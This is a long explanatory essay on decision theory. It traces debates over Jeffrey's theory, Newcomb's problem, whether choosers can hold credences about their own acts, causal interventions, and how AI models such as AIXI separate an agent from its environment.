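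Jeffrey wrote of the impartiality axiom, "The axiom is there because we need it," and justified it by the plausibility of the theorem it helps to prove. Broome agrees that this is unsatisfactory but thinks the same is true of Savage's fourth postulate, which does the same job. In *The Logic of Decision*, his notes for a talk in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) compares impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

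Bolker published the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied it to Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). If an agent's preferences meet all these conditions, there is a probability function P and a function v such that she prefers A to B exactly when v(A)/P(A) is greater than v(B)/P(B). The function v is desirability multiplied by probability. Like P, it adds up over mutually exclusive propositions, but it can be negative. For the walker, v is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 for taking the umbrella and 0.75 × 4 = 3 for leaving it, which makes 4.25 for the two together.

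Savage's theorem yields exactly one probability function, but Bolker's usually yields many. Suppose an agent cares only about where a pointer stops on a dial from 0 to 1, like the one in Savage's pointer example, and prefers it to stop further right. She ranks any set of positions by its average, so the left half gets 0.25, the whole dial 0.5 and the right half 0.75. This ranking fits an agent who thinks every position equally likely and gives position x a desirability of x. It also fits an agent who thinks the likelihood of a position is proportional to x and gives it a desirability of −1/x. The second agent's values for the left half, the whole dial and the right half are −4, −2 and −1⅓, and she ranks all sets of positions in the same order as the first.

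The first agent thinks the pointer has a 1/2 chance of stopping in the left half, and the second thinks it has a 1/4 chance. The first also thinks the pointer will probably stop below 0.6, and the second disagrees. An observer who knew all of an agent's preferences between propositions about the dial still couldn't tell which of the two she was looking at. The same two probabilities, 1/2 and 1/4, appeared in Savage's example, where his theorem yielded the wrong one.

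### Ranking only what can happen

Savage gets a unique answer because his agent must also rank impossible prospects. Broome's example is a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, but a coin toss can't control the weather.

Bolker thought this was unreasonable to ask. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* quotes him as saying that a decision maker should not have to express preferences about "events or lotteries he feels cannot occur". He adds that people could just as well have named the objection after Jeffrey. Jeffrey thought the main virtue of his theory was that it makes no use of the notion of a gamble "or of any ...".

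In Jeffrey's version of the umbrella problem, the walker no longer ranks Savage's nine functions. She ranks the 15 possible propositions that the four cells of Jeffrey's table generate, such as "it rains" and "either it rains or I take the umbrella". She thinks each of them might be true. She may not need a preference about some of them, but she can rank them all without supposing that the weather works differently from how she thinks it does.

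Bolker's theorem needs infinitely many propositions, so the 15 have to be divided further by coin tosses or something similar. The coins in Jeffrey's algebra only have to land, not bring about the weather, so the objection to Savage still applies. The tosses could look like a way of letting gambles back in, though, and Bolker's remark about the "thin disguise" suggests that he felt some unease about this.

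The drawback is a weaker uniqueness result, since an agent's preferences don't generally fix a single set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored the theory, since many of them think that preferences are all one can learn about a person's mind from her behaviour. Joyce thinks economists expect too much of preferences. He says a Buddhist who had got rid of all her desires could still think some events unlikely. He proves that the probabilities become unique again if the theory also includes the agent's comparisons of probability, with their own axioms and two conditions linking them to her preferences. Unbounded preferences would also make the probabilities unique, though Joyce doubts that anyone should have them.

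Joyce's answer seems good enough for the question of whether the agent stands outside the world. An agent can have a definite credence that she will take her umbrella even if nobody could infer that credence from her preferences.

### Newcomb's problem as a joint distribution

Jeffrey's theory turns Newcomb's problem into a table of four probabilities. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 that she will take one box, and thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time about people who take one box and also about people who take both:

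| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| She takes both | 0.005 | 0.495 |

Given that she takes one box, the probability that it is full is 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99. With dollars as the unit, the desirability of taking one box is therefore 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, the probability of a full box is 0.01, and the desirability is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. Under evidential decision theory, she should take one box.

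Her credence about what she will do doesn't affect the result, because it cancels out. Suppose she gives one-boxing a credence of only 0.001 and two-boxing 0.999. The four cells become 0.00099 and 0.00001 in the top row, and 0.00999 and 0.98901 in the bottom row. Dividing the top row by 0.001 gives 0.99 and 0.01, as before, and dividing the bottom row by 0.999 gives 0.01 and 0.99. The values are still $990,000 and $11,000, so she doesn't have to predict her choice correctly to evaluate it. This works for any credence except zero and one, which raise a separate problem about conditioning on an act with probability zero.

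The calculation does depend on whether "right 99% of the time" means the probability of the prediction given the act or of the act given the prediction. In the first table, 99% of full boxes are in front of people who take one box, compared with about 9% in the second. Jeffrey points out that if a problem fixes the probabilities in both directions, it also fixes the agent's credence in her own act, and 99% both ways forces that credence to be exactly 0.5. He thought Newcomb problems were ill posed for this reason, and he built on the point in his account of how credences change during deliberation. In an ordinary decision, he says, the probabilities of the states given the acts stay fixed while the probabilities of the acts change, as the two tables assume.

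The same algebra can also be used to recommend two-boxing. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, weights propositions that the agent can't influence, here the contents of the box, by their unconditional probabilities instead of their probabilities given the act. In the first table the box is full with probability 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. In the second it is full with probability 0.01098, so one-boxing is worth $10,980 and two-boxing $11,980. These values depend on what the agent thinks she will do, but two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more.

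Many philosophers think the second calculation is the right one for choosing. Broome describes a person who plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who thinks as she does. If both act nicely, each gets 5. If both act nastily, each gets 1. If only one acts nastily, she gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each thinks the other will match her with probability 0.9. Acting nicely then has a desirability of 4.5 and acting nastily one of 1.6, though acting nastily gives a player more whatever her twin does. Broome says that Jeffrey's theory, taken as a theory of decision, seems "to have muddled evidence with cause".

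But Broome still accepts the theory as an account of how good things would be. In that sense, it would be better for the player if she acted nicely, and if she somehow learned that she was going to, she would be right to be pleased. Joyce similarly rejects Jeffrey's rule for choosing but keeps his account of belief and desire, because he thinks causal decision theory can't be stated properly without it. On his view, evidential and causal decision theorists both value an act by supposing that the agent performs it, and they disagree only about which kind of supposition to use. So accepting that acts are events does not commit anyone to taking one box.

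### Testing the reply

Version 1 of the charge fails against Jeffrey's theory. The walker has a credence of 0.25 that she will take her umbrella, and she could also have credences about what she will believe tomorrow. Some philosophers doubt that an agent should have credences about an act while she is deciding whether to do it, but they object that the theory puts too much of the agent into her world.

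Version 2 also fails as a criticism of the framework. Jeffrey doesn't need a function from acts to outcomes specified in advance, because getting wet is just another proposition, which has one probability given that the walker leaves her umbrella and another given that she takes it. Nothing has to stay fixed while she compares the two acts. If Demski and Garrabrant ask what Emmy is comparing her action with, an evidential decision theorist can answer that she is comparing the worlds in which she takes that action with the worlds in which she takes another, and that she has credences about both because she doesn't yet know which kind of world she is in.

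The case of the two robots with the same program becomes easy. If Emmy is certain that the second robot will move as she does, "I raise my arm and it doesn't" has probability zero and drops out of the algebra. The desirability of raising her arm is then the desirability of both robots raising their arms. Unlike in Aumann's model, she doesn't have to consider the mismatched case.

A causal decision theorist who works in Jeffrey's algebra reintroduces part of version 2, because she needs states that the acts don't influence. Skyrms says that identifying these states takes a further judgment about causes. An evidential decision theorist doesn't need such states, because the requirement comes from the causal decision rule.

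### Which propositions are hers to make true

In the umbrella table, "it doesn't rain" has a desirability of 8.75, well above either of the walker's acts. If she had to make the most desirable proposition true, she would have to stop the rain, which she can't do. But "it doesn't rain" and "I take the umbrella" are both sets of worlds with a probability and a desirability, and nothing in the algebra marks which of them is up to her. In his 1974 essay, Jeffrey says that an agent should choose from the top of her ranking among the prospects she takes to be options, so someone has to specify which prospects those are.

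According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, acts are special only in their "substantive content". It adds that the agent seems to assess her own options from a third-person point of view, which is arguably a weakness in a model of how things look to her. Skyrms also thinks that applying the theory to a decision means identifying the propositions the agent can make true if she pleases, and that this "requires causal judgment". Jeffrey's claim to use no causal notions therefore holds for computing how desirable an act is, but not for identifying it as an act.

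Lepage (2001), in *Qu'est-ce qu'un acte jugé faisable ?* ("What is an act judged feasible?"), tries to define, using only an agent's credences and desires, which acts she thinks she can perform. He proposes that A should become nearly certain if she decides to make it true, and that A should be more probable if she decides on it than if she decides against it. The second condition handles the case of someone wired to a device that will switch on the light whenever he decides not to. The light will come on whatever he decides, so Lepage says he cannot regard switching it on as a feasible act.

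He then finds an apparent counterexample to the two conditions. A security chief knows that a hijacker will spare his hostages if the state frees some prisoners and kill them if it doesn't. Both "the prisoners go free" and "the hostages live" meet the conditions, but only the prisoners' release seems to be up to the chief, since the hijacker decides whether the hostages live. Besides the agent's initial credences, the conditions also use the credences she would have on deciding to do A, so they assume that one can already tell a decision from other events.

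Schwarz also objects that Jeffrey's framework doesn't tell us which propositions count as options, and he later offers his own account. *Subjective Naturalism* recommends the framework as a starting point for describing embedded agents, but mentions in a footnote that one of its co-authors thinks more is needed to represent how an agent comes to see herself as having control over something.

This gap is smaller than the one in Savage's theory, but it partly restores the Cartesian boundary. If a theorist gives the agent a fixed list of options, the list works much like the buttons on Alexei's controller. But "I take the umbrella" is also an event in the walker's world, so other people can predict it and she can have evidence about it.

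## From the 1970s: can a chooser treat her own choice as one more event?

Jeffrey's walker has a credence of 0.25 that she will take her umbrella. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks she shouldn't have any such credence while she is deciding. He argues in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977) that an adequate model of a decision must not give the agent probabilities for her own acts. If he is right, Savage was right to leave them out, and version 1 of the charge is wrong to treat their absence as a defect.

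Spohn has one argument about what such credences are for and another about how anyone could measure them. The argument about their use runs:

1. A decision model should represent only the beliefs and desires that show in a person's choices and preferences.
2. People choose the act they like best, however likely they think they are to do it, so credences in acts never show there.
3. Therefore, a decision model should not contain credences in acts.

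The argument about measurement relies on bets:

1. If someone has a credence in a proposition, it shows in the odds at which she will bet on it.
2. Whether she will bet on her own act depends on how much she stands to gain, whatever the odds.
3. Therefore, she has no credence in her own act.

Suppose the forecast improves and the walker's credence in rain drops to 0.1. Taking the umbrella is still worth 5, but leaving it is now worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she plans to leave it. Then a friend offers her a free bet that pays 10 if she takes the umbrella. Taking it is now worth 5 + 10 = 15, so she accepts the bet and takes the umbrella, even if a minute earlier she was almost sure that she wouldn't take it.

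Charging her for the bet doesn't help. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* gives figures that fit her case. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 leaves her 5 ahead if she takes the umbrella. That raises the value of taking it to 10, so she buys the bet. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 leaves her only 2 ahead, which raises the value of taking it only to 7, so she refuses. Both bets cost two thirds of the prize, so someone whose bets followed her credence would treat them the same way.

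Spohn's principle also rules out credences in events that depend on the agent's acts. The student thinks he will pass with probability 0.8 if he studies and 0.3 if he doesn't. If he also has a credence of 0.55 that he will pass, then his credence that he will study has to be (0.55 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5. So a model that doesn't assign a credence to his studying can't assign one to his passing either.

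People say things like "It's very unlikely that I'll wear shorts outdoors next winter." Spohn takes this as a prediction about the decisions the speaker will face. She doubts that the temperature will go above 20 degrees, or that anyone will offer her 1,000 marks to wear them. He thinks the remark is out of place once she has to decide whether to wear the shorts.

Spohn prefers a model by Peter Fishburn in which each act comes with its own probabilities for the outcomes. The model includes the student's 0.8 and 0.3 but no probability that he will study. It avoids version 2 of the charge because no state has to stay fixed while the student compares his options. Spohn deliberately accepts version 1.

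Evidential decision theory may not need probabilities for the agent's own acts. Its formula for the value of an act uses only conditional credences, such as the probability of passing given studying. Textbooks define that as the probability of both divided by the probability of studying, but Rabinowicz argues that someone can have the conditional credence without the other two. Bolker's theorem would need larger changes, because it derives probabilities for every proposition in the algebra, including the acts.

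### Levi's argument

The philosopher Isaac Levi gave the view its slogan, that deliberation crowds out prediction. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, restates his own argument for it:

1. An act is an option for a chooser only if she isn't certain that she won't do it.
2. If she has credences in her options, they equal the rates at which she would bet on them.
3. A chooser who prefers one option to all the others would pay the whole prize for a bet on it, which is a rate of 1.
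4. So she is certain that she will take the option she prefers, and the others are not options after all.
5. But principles of rational choice have no work to do unless they can rule out something that was an option.
6. Therefore, a chooser should not have credences in her options.

The step about paying the whole prize follows from treating the bet and the act as one decision. On the original forecast, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4. Suppose someone offers the walker a bet that costs 10 and pays 10 if she takes the umbrella. She can now take the umbrella with the bet (5 + 10 − 10 = 5), take it without the bet (5), leave it with the bet (4 − 10 = −6) or leave it without the bet (4). Betting and taking the umbrella is as good as any other option, so she has no objection to paying 10 for a prize of 10.

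Levi thinks a chooser could have such credences, but that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation, because she couldn't use them to work out the value of anything. He doesn't say that she would contradict herself by having them.

### Which premises the critics reject

Rabinowicz agrees that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options, but he rejects the premise that credences are betting rates. Against Levi, he points out that a package can be acceptable even when one part of it isn't. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts whether he will swerve. Similarly, the walker may be willing to take the umbrella and bet that she will, but not to bet while she is unsure what she will do.

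Levi answers that such doubts cannot arise. Betting and taking the umbrella is one of her options, so if she chooses it, she does both. If she had to consider the bet by itself, with no control over whether she takes the umbrella, she would no longer be deliberating about the umbrella, and Levi allows her to have credences about taking it in that case.

Levi and Rabinowicz both accept that the price she would pay for a bet on her own choice doesn't measure how unsure she is. Levi concludes that she should have no credence about what she will choose, while Rabinowicz concludes that betting is the wrong way to measure it. Rabinowicz's conclusion seems better. A thermometer that heats the water can't be used to find out how warm the water was before, but the water still had a temperature.

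Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would measure her credence. The walker agrees on a price for a bet that pays 10 if she takes the umbrella, before she finds out whether she will be the buyer or the seller. Since she has no idea which side she will be on, the money gives her no reason to take the umbrella or leave it. If she judges the deal by the worse of its two expected results, and her credence is 0.25, the only price she can accept is 2.50. She would expect to lose 0.50 as the buyer at a price of 3, or as the seller at a price of 2. He admits that people are rarely this ignorant about which side they will be on, so the method has little practical use.

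Spohn's argument about use doesn't depend on bets. Rabinowicz disputes its premise that an agent's credences about her own acts do nothing. If the walker thinks she is very unlikely to cancel her trip, she can spend less time thinking about cancelling. Such credences can also explain why some people can't settle on a choice. In one example, a man believes that Death has predicted which of two cities he will flee to and will be waiting there. As he leans towards Damascus, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so Aleppo looks better. As he then leans towards Aleppo, Damascus looks better for the same reason.

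Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also thinks these credences have uses, and he describes the problems with banning them. A diner may think in the afternoon that he is 50% likely to order red wine at seven. On Levi's view, he must drop that credence when he starts to deliberate and regain it when he has chosen, though he has learned nothing that would justify dropping it. The ban also rules out credences about other events linked to his choice. If he is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a credence about whether she will worry. If he has a twin who always chooses as he does, he can't have one about the twin's choice. Emmy, while deciding whether to raise her arm, could have no credence about what the second robot will do.

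Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps like these are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she came across new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, and there is no better figure to give until she has finished. Anyone who needs time to revise her beliefs will have gaps of this kind, and deliberating about an act is one way of revising beliefs.

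In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), their other paper on the subject, Liu and Price accept Spohn's betting argument for one meaning of "credence". Frank Ramsey, who worked out the idea of credence as a guide to action in 1926, measured it by a person's choices among gambles. A gamble on one's own present choice just adds a reward to that choice, so in Ramsey's sense there is no credence to measure. But Liu and Price deny that this shows agents in general have no credences about their own present choices. Someone could carry a phone that predicts what he will do, and if his credences include the phone's, he has credences about his own acts. They conclude that much of the dispute is about words.

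They do think something real lies behind it. Suppose the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and also whether he expects to order it. The guest can't treat these as separate questions, because he finds out what he will order by deciding. A waiter who has watched him all week can predict his order from evidence alone.

Joyce presents himself as an opponent of Levi. He treats intentions as a special kind of belief, so an agent who is partly decided has a credence in her act. He also rejects Levi's use of bets to measure that credence. But Liu and Price quote him as saying that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should." He adds that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. This is close to Levi's position, except that Joyce keeps the credences and holds that they have no bearing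 on which act is best.

### Jeffrey's inputs

Jeffrey gave the chooser credences in her acts, as his theory requires, but he also gave them a special role. In *Decision* he says that a decision-maker treats the probabilities of her options as "inputs, driving the mechanism, not driven by it". As the student makes up his mind to study, his credence in studying rises towards 1. His credence in passing rises towards 0.8, because his credences in passing if he studies (0.8) and if he doesn't (0.3) stay the same. Jeffrey calls this constancy rigidity, and he thinks it shows that someone regards studying as a cause of passing. The student's credence in having studied given a pass, by contrast, changes.

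Jeffrey's point that a Newcomb problem can fix the agent's credence in her own act follows from a short derivation. Let A be "she takes one box" and B be "the opaque box is full". Write p for P(B | A), p′ for P(B | not A), and q for P(A | B). The probability that she takes one box and finds it full can be worked out from the act or from the contents, and the same goes for the probability that she takes both and the opaque box is full:

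P(A) × p = P(B) × q

P(not A) × p′ = P(B) × (1 − q)

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one removes P(B), and rearranging gives the odds on her act:

P(A) / P(not A) = (q × p′) / ((1 − q) × p)

If the predictor is right 99% of the time given each act, then p is 0.99 and p′ is 0.01. If he is also right 99% of the time given each prediction, then q is 0.99. The odds are (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) = 1, so her credence that she will take one box is one half.

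Deliberation should end with that credence close to 0 or 1. If the story fixes all these figures, her credence can't change, so she can never make up her mind. This is one of Jeffrey's reasons for doubting that Newcomb's problem is a decision problem. The reason isn't strong by itself, because the story can leave out q and give only the predictor's accuracy for each act.

Jeffrey's better reason is that even p and p′ would not stay fixed. He imagines the agent and the predictor each drawing a ticket from an urn that holds "one box" and "both boxes" tickets in an unknown proportion. The tickets determine her choice and his prediction. At first she thinks every proportion equally likely, so the box is 2/3 likely to be full if she takes one box and 1/3 likely if she takes both. As she becomes surer that the urn holds mostly "both boxes" tickets, she can infer less about his draw from hers. When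 she is about 99.9% sure that she will take both, the two probabilities differ by only 0.001. After that, taking both has the higher value even on Jeffrey's own formula.

His more down-to-earth case comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suggested in the 1950s that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Suppose for the example that Fisher was right and that smoking itself is harmless. Jeffrey gives a smoker a 0.3 chance of having the bad form of the gene. With the bad form, she has a 0.9 chance of continuing to smoke and a 0.2 chance of cancer. With the good form, the chances are 0.5 and 0.01. Then

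P(cancer | continues) = (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.62 = 0.093

P(cancer | quits) = (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.38 = 0.025

where 0.62 and 0.38 are her overall chances of continuing and quitting. Continuing looks dangerous. But if she became sure that she had the bad form, both figures would be 0.2, and if she became sure that she had the good form, both would be 0.01. Her credence in her act isn't an input here, because her credence about the gene drives it. Jeffrey says that such a smoker isn't so much making up her mind as finding out how it is already made up.

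So Jeffrey, who had made the agent's acts part of nature, ended up denying that an agent faces a decision if she sees her choice and the outcome as effects of one hidden cause. This makes version 3 of the charge a test for what counts as a choice. The test looks too strict, because people who know that their upbringing shapes both their choices and other things they care about still have to choose. Jeffrey wasn't settled on it, and he notes that elsewhere he had accepted that Newcomb's problem is a real decision and that taking both boxes is the right answer.

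In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that Jeffrey overlooks how closely an agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are tied to what causes those acts. By making up her mind, she creates evidence about what she will do, and that evidence can outweigh any correlation she believed in beforehand. She can therefore see herself as free to take either option, and Newcomb's problem remains a counterexample to evidential decision theory.

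### Cutting the arrows

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the most widely used way to represent a choice as free of such correlations. In his causal models, arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a rule that gives its probability for every setting of its direct causes. An intervention, written do(x), deletes the arrows into a variable, like the finger on the barometer needle, and leaves every other variable's rule unchanged.

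Fisher's hypothesis has one arrow from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer. To find the smoker's chance of cancer if she intervenes to continue, one deletes the arrow from the gene to smoking, which leaves the chance of the bad gene at 0.3:

P(cancer | do(continues)) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067

The figure for do(quits) is also 0.067, so on this hypothesis she may as well carry on if she enjoys it. In Newcomb's problem, the same deletion makes the opaque box equally likely to be full whichever act she considers, which favours taking both boxes.

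Version 3 of the charge is aimed at this deletion, and Pearl himself says that the deletion depends on something outside the model. In the second edition of *Causality*, he considers someone who asks how there can be two models to compare when physics describes only one world. He answers that if a model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside to intervene. Scientists avoid this by studying a piece of the universe and treating the rest as background. The direction from cause to effect then depends on what they choose to leave out.

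Critics can use this remark, because it amounts to admitting that the boundary around the agent is part of the model and can't be found in the physics. But it helps them less than it may seem to, because Emmy is much smaller than her world. She will never reason with a model of all of it, and she can always leave the causes of her choice out of the model she uses. That becomes risky when something she has left out also affects something she has kept in, as in Newcomb's problem.

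### Putting the causes back in

Spohn later drew his decision models as graphs in which no arrows lead into the act, and he notes that these are Pearl's models after the arrows into the act have been deleted. He had been what he calls an "ardent two-boxer" since 1976, but in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* he puts the causes of the act back into the model and concludes that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem.

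He starts from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay a person $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, the person intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make him ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check his intention, and he gets the money even if he never drinks. By noon the scan will be over, so he will have no reason to drink. He can see this in advance, so it seems he can't form the intention.

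Spohn adds a variable for the decision itself, meaning the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention. He calls a model with such a variable reflexive. If the man decides only at noon, his decision affects only whether he drinks, and he should decide not to. If he decides before midnight, his decision causes both the scanner's result and the drinking. Deciding to drink then brings him $10,000 and a few hours' illness, so he should decide to drink. Spohn counts someone as decided only if he also means not to reconsider, so at noon the man drinks without thinking about it again.

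In Newcomb's problem, Spohn likewise makes the agent's decision a common cause of the prediction and the act. If the predictor's forecast matches her decision 99% of the time, then deciding to take one box causes that box to be full with probability 0.99, and even under causal decision theory that decision is worth $990,000. Leaving the decision out of the graph turns its effect on both the prediction and the act into an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow", because no causation really runs backwards in time.

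The result depends on what the common cause is. In a similar graph from 1982, Ellery Eells placed it earlier in the causal chain, in some unknown factor that influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. On Eells's graph, deciding on one box does not affect the prediction, so she should take both. Spohn's treatment of smoking shows the same contrast. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, someone with the desire may as well smoke, but if the desire itself causes cancer, she is better off without the desire.

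Spohn's account requires the agent to have decided before the predictor made his forecast, though she may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. He suggests that she was committed to taking only one box all along without having thought about it, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

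Another difficulty is that including more causes doesn't settle where the agent's control begins. In Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem, no arrows lead into the decision, so the model treats the decision just as older models treated the act. The boundary has moved from the act of taking the box to the mental state that causes it. A predictor who has read an AI system's source code knows about even earlier causes. Someone could add those to the graph too, and then ask whether the agent gets to decide about them.

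### Getting the same answer without the cut

Eells and Jeffrey hoped to show that a chooser who knows enough about herself doesn't need to delete anything. For example, once Fisher's smoker knows which form of the gene she has, her act gives her no further information about cancer, and conditioning gives the same answer as intervening. Eells argued that a rational agent can usually get such information by introspection, because any hidden cause can influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires, and she can find out what those are.

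Huttegger treats this as a process. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem starts with some credence that she will take one box. That credence is evidence about the prediction, so it affects her credence that the opaque box is full. This can change how she values her options, which changes her credence about what she will do. She repeats this until she has nothing more to learn. If by then she has all the evidence about the box that her act could give her, evidential decision theory agrees with causal decision theory and recommends taking both boxes.

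Skyrms had shown that deliberation of this kind doesn't reliably make the two theories agree. Huttegger changes one of the assumptions that Skyrms shared with Eells and Jeffrey, and finds plausible models in which it does. In these models, the theories conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective, for example when she thinks she might not do what she decides. If the models describe deliberation well, an agent's credences about her own acts are useful, contrary to Spohn's premise. The models also weaken version 3, because an agent who sees her choice as an effect of earlier causes can still reach the answer that the deletion gives.

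### An error about physics or a feature of deliberation

Nobody in this dispute says that choices have no causes, so version 3, read as a claim about physics, doesn't apply to any of these philosophers. Spohn's 1977 principle applies to acts under the agent's complete control, but he explains that this control is relative to the model. Walking across town counts as an act in a model that ignores possible obstacles, but not in one that represents each step.

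Many of them would say the boundary belongs to the point of view of someone deliberating. They trace the idea to Kant, who held that the same action can be seen as both a natural event and a free one. Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision*, a paper for the Aristotelian Society, that talk of separate points of view goes too far. She thinks it is enough to say that "Will I lose the match?" and "Shall I lose the match?" are different questions with different kinds of reasons. Evidence about the players bears on the first, and what the person asking would gain by losing bears on the second.

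In one of Hieronymi's examples, neuroscientists have put a chip in someone's brain and tell her that they will make her decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, but to walk intentionally she still has to decide to. She can do that without forgetting the prediction, and she may even set off early because she would rather not wait. Hieronymi also distinguishes what is certain from what one's efforts can't change. A patient with a 30% risk of an illness that nothing can prevent has no decision to make about getting it, though the outcome is uncertain. Someone who is sure that she will marry her partner does have a decision to make, because the wedding depends on her decision.

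This directly challenges Levi's premise that an act is an option only if the chooser isn't certain that she won't do it. It also weakens Spohn's position. Hieronymi's walker can treat her choice as one more event, predict it and plan around it, but she still has to make it.

Her distinction explains why a prediction can't replace a choice, but it doesn't justify deleting the arrows. An evidential decision theorist agrees that "I'll probably take one box" is no reason to take one box, and in her calculation that credence cancels out. She still thinks the link between her act and the contents of the box matters to what she should do. A causal decision theorist who deletes the link needs a further premise, that an act is only as good as what it brings about. That premise may well be true, and Jack's limousine is a good argument for it. But it is a claim about which reasons count, and deliberating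 doesn't require anyone to accept it.

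## 2000 to 2018: AI theorists state the charge

AI theorists arrived at the charge through a model of their own. In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defined the ideal learner now known as AIXI. The agent and its environment are two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on a tape that the agent reads. Each machine also has a working tape that the other can't read. Every percept includes a reward, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and 0 at all other times. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over a lifetime of m cycles.

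### AIXI in one line

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for the action in cycle k:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

where the last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and U is a universal computer that runs it. Given the actions a₁ to aₘ, the program outputs observations (o) and rewards (r). Only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far stay in the sum. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^−ℓ(q), so each extra bit halves it. The square bracket is the total future reward. Each Σ to the left of the bracket averages over the percepts the agent might receive, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because a later action can depend on percepts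 that the agent hasn't seen yet.

Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and only two programs fit its history (in reality, infinitely many would). A 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. A 5-bit program gives 0 for going left and 3 for going right. Going left scores 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 and going right scores 1/32 × 3 ≈ 0.094, so AIXI goes left. If an earlier percept had contradicted the shorter program, AIXI would go right.

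This is a much larger version of the umbrella table. The columns are programs, the rows are policies, and each cell holds the total reward that a policy earns in a program. As in Savage's formula, the weight of a column doesn't depend on the row. Each program specifies the outcome of every sequence of actions, so AIXI's states resemble the functions from acts to outcomes that Gibbard and Harper used. AIXI can therefore represent a world that reacts to its actions in any computable way. If it played Newcomb's problem many times and tried both options, a short program in which taking one box yields a million and taking both yields a thousand would fit its history well, and AIXI would take one box.

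But AIXI has no credences about its own actions, so version 1 of the charge is true of it. In the notation he used in 2000, Hutter underlined whatever has a probability, and he wrote that the actions are "always conditions, i.e. never underlined".

### Two separations

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes "an impregnable separation" between AIXI and its environment, with one channel for percepts and another for actions. To show what this leaves out, he imagines an agent facing a box of prizes. The agent can take one prize, or crack the box open and take ten. Cracking it takes a very long computation, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects that the agent is too hot. The agent's reward therefore depends on how it works out its answer as well as on which answer it gives. In Hutter's model the environment receives only the answer,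 so no environment program can represent this box. Adding "think for an hour" to the list of actions would not solve the problem, because deciding how long to think would also produce heat.

The other separation is that every environment AIXI considers is a program, while AIXI's own choices are only limit-computable. An algorithm can guess repeatedly and eventually settle on the right action, but nobody running it can tell when it has settled. An agent built to follow the formula exactly would compute forever without acting.

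Limiting the agent to manageable programs doesn't remove this separation. Hutter's 2000 paper includes a bounded version that runs every program of up to l bits for t steps in each cycle. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, that is about two million programs and two billion steps per cycle. Soares points out that a predictor of this kind takes more than t steps per cycle, so any world that contains it does too. Since the predictor considers only worlds that take at most t steps, it assigns zero probability to its own existence. This counts against the view that version 4 is only a complaint about idealisation, because even an agent with limited computation can't be part of any world it considers.

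Hutter recognized that real agents have bodies. He imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain and a reward that depends partly on its battery level. He also asks whether AIXI would build a model of its own algorithm, and leaves the question open. An approximation of AIXI had by then learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules in advance. Separating the agent from its environment causes no problems in these games. By 2015 the complaint had its usual name. A chapter in Hibbard (2015), *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts "Cartesian dualist agents" that have unlimited resources with agents whose resources are limited.

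### An environment that computes the agent

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) tried to remove both separations. They call the usual set-up "reminiscent of dualism in the theory of mind" and warn that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't realise that something could alter its memory.

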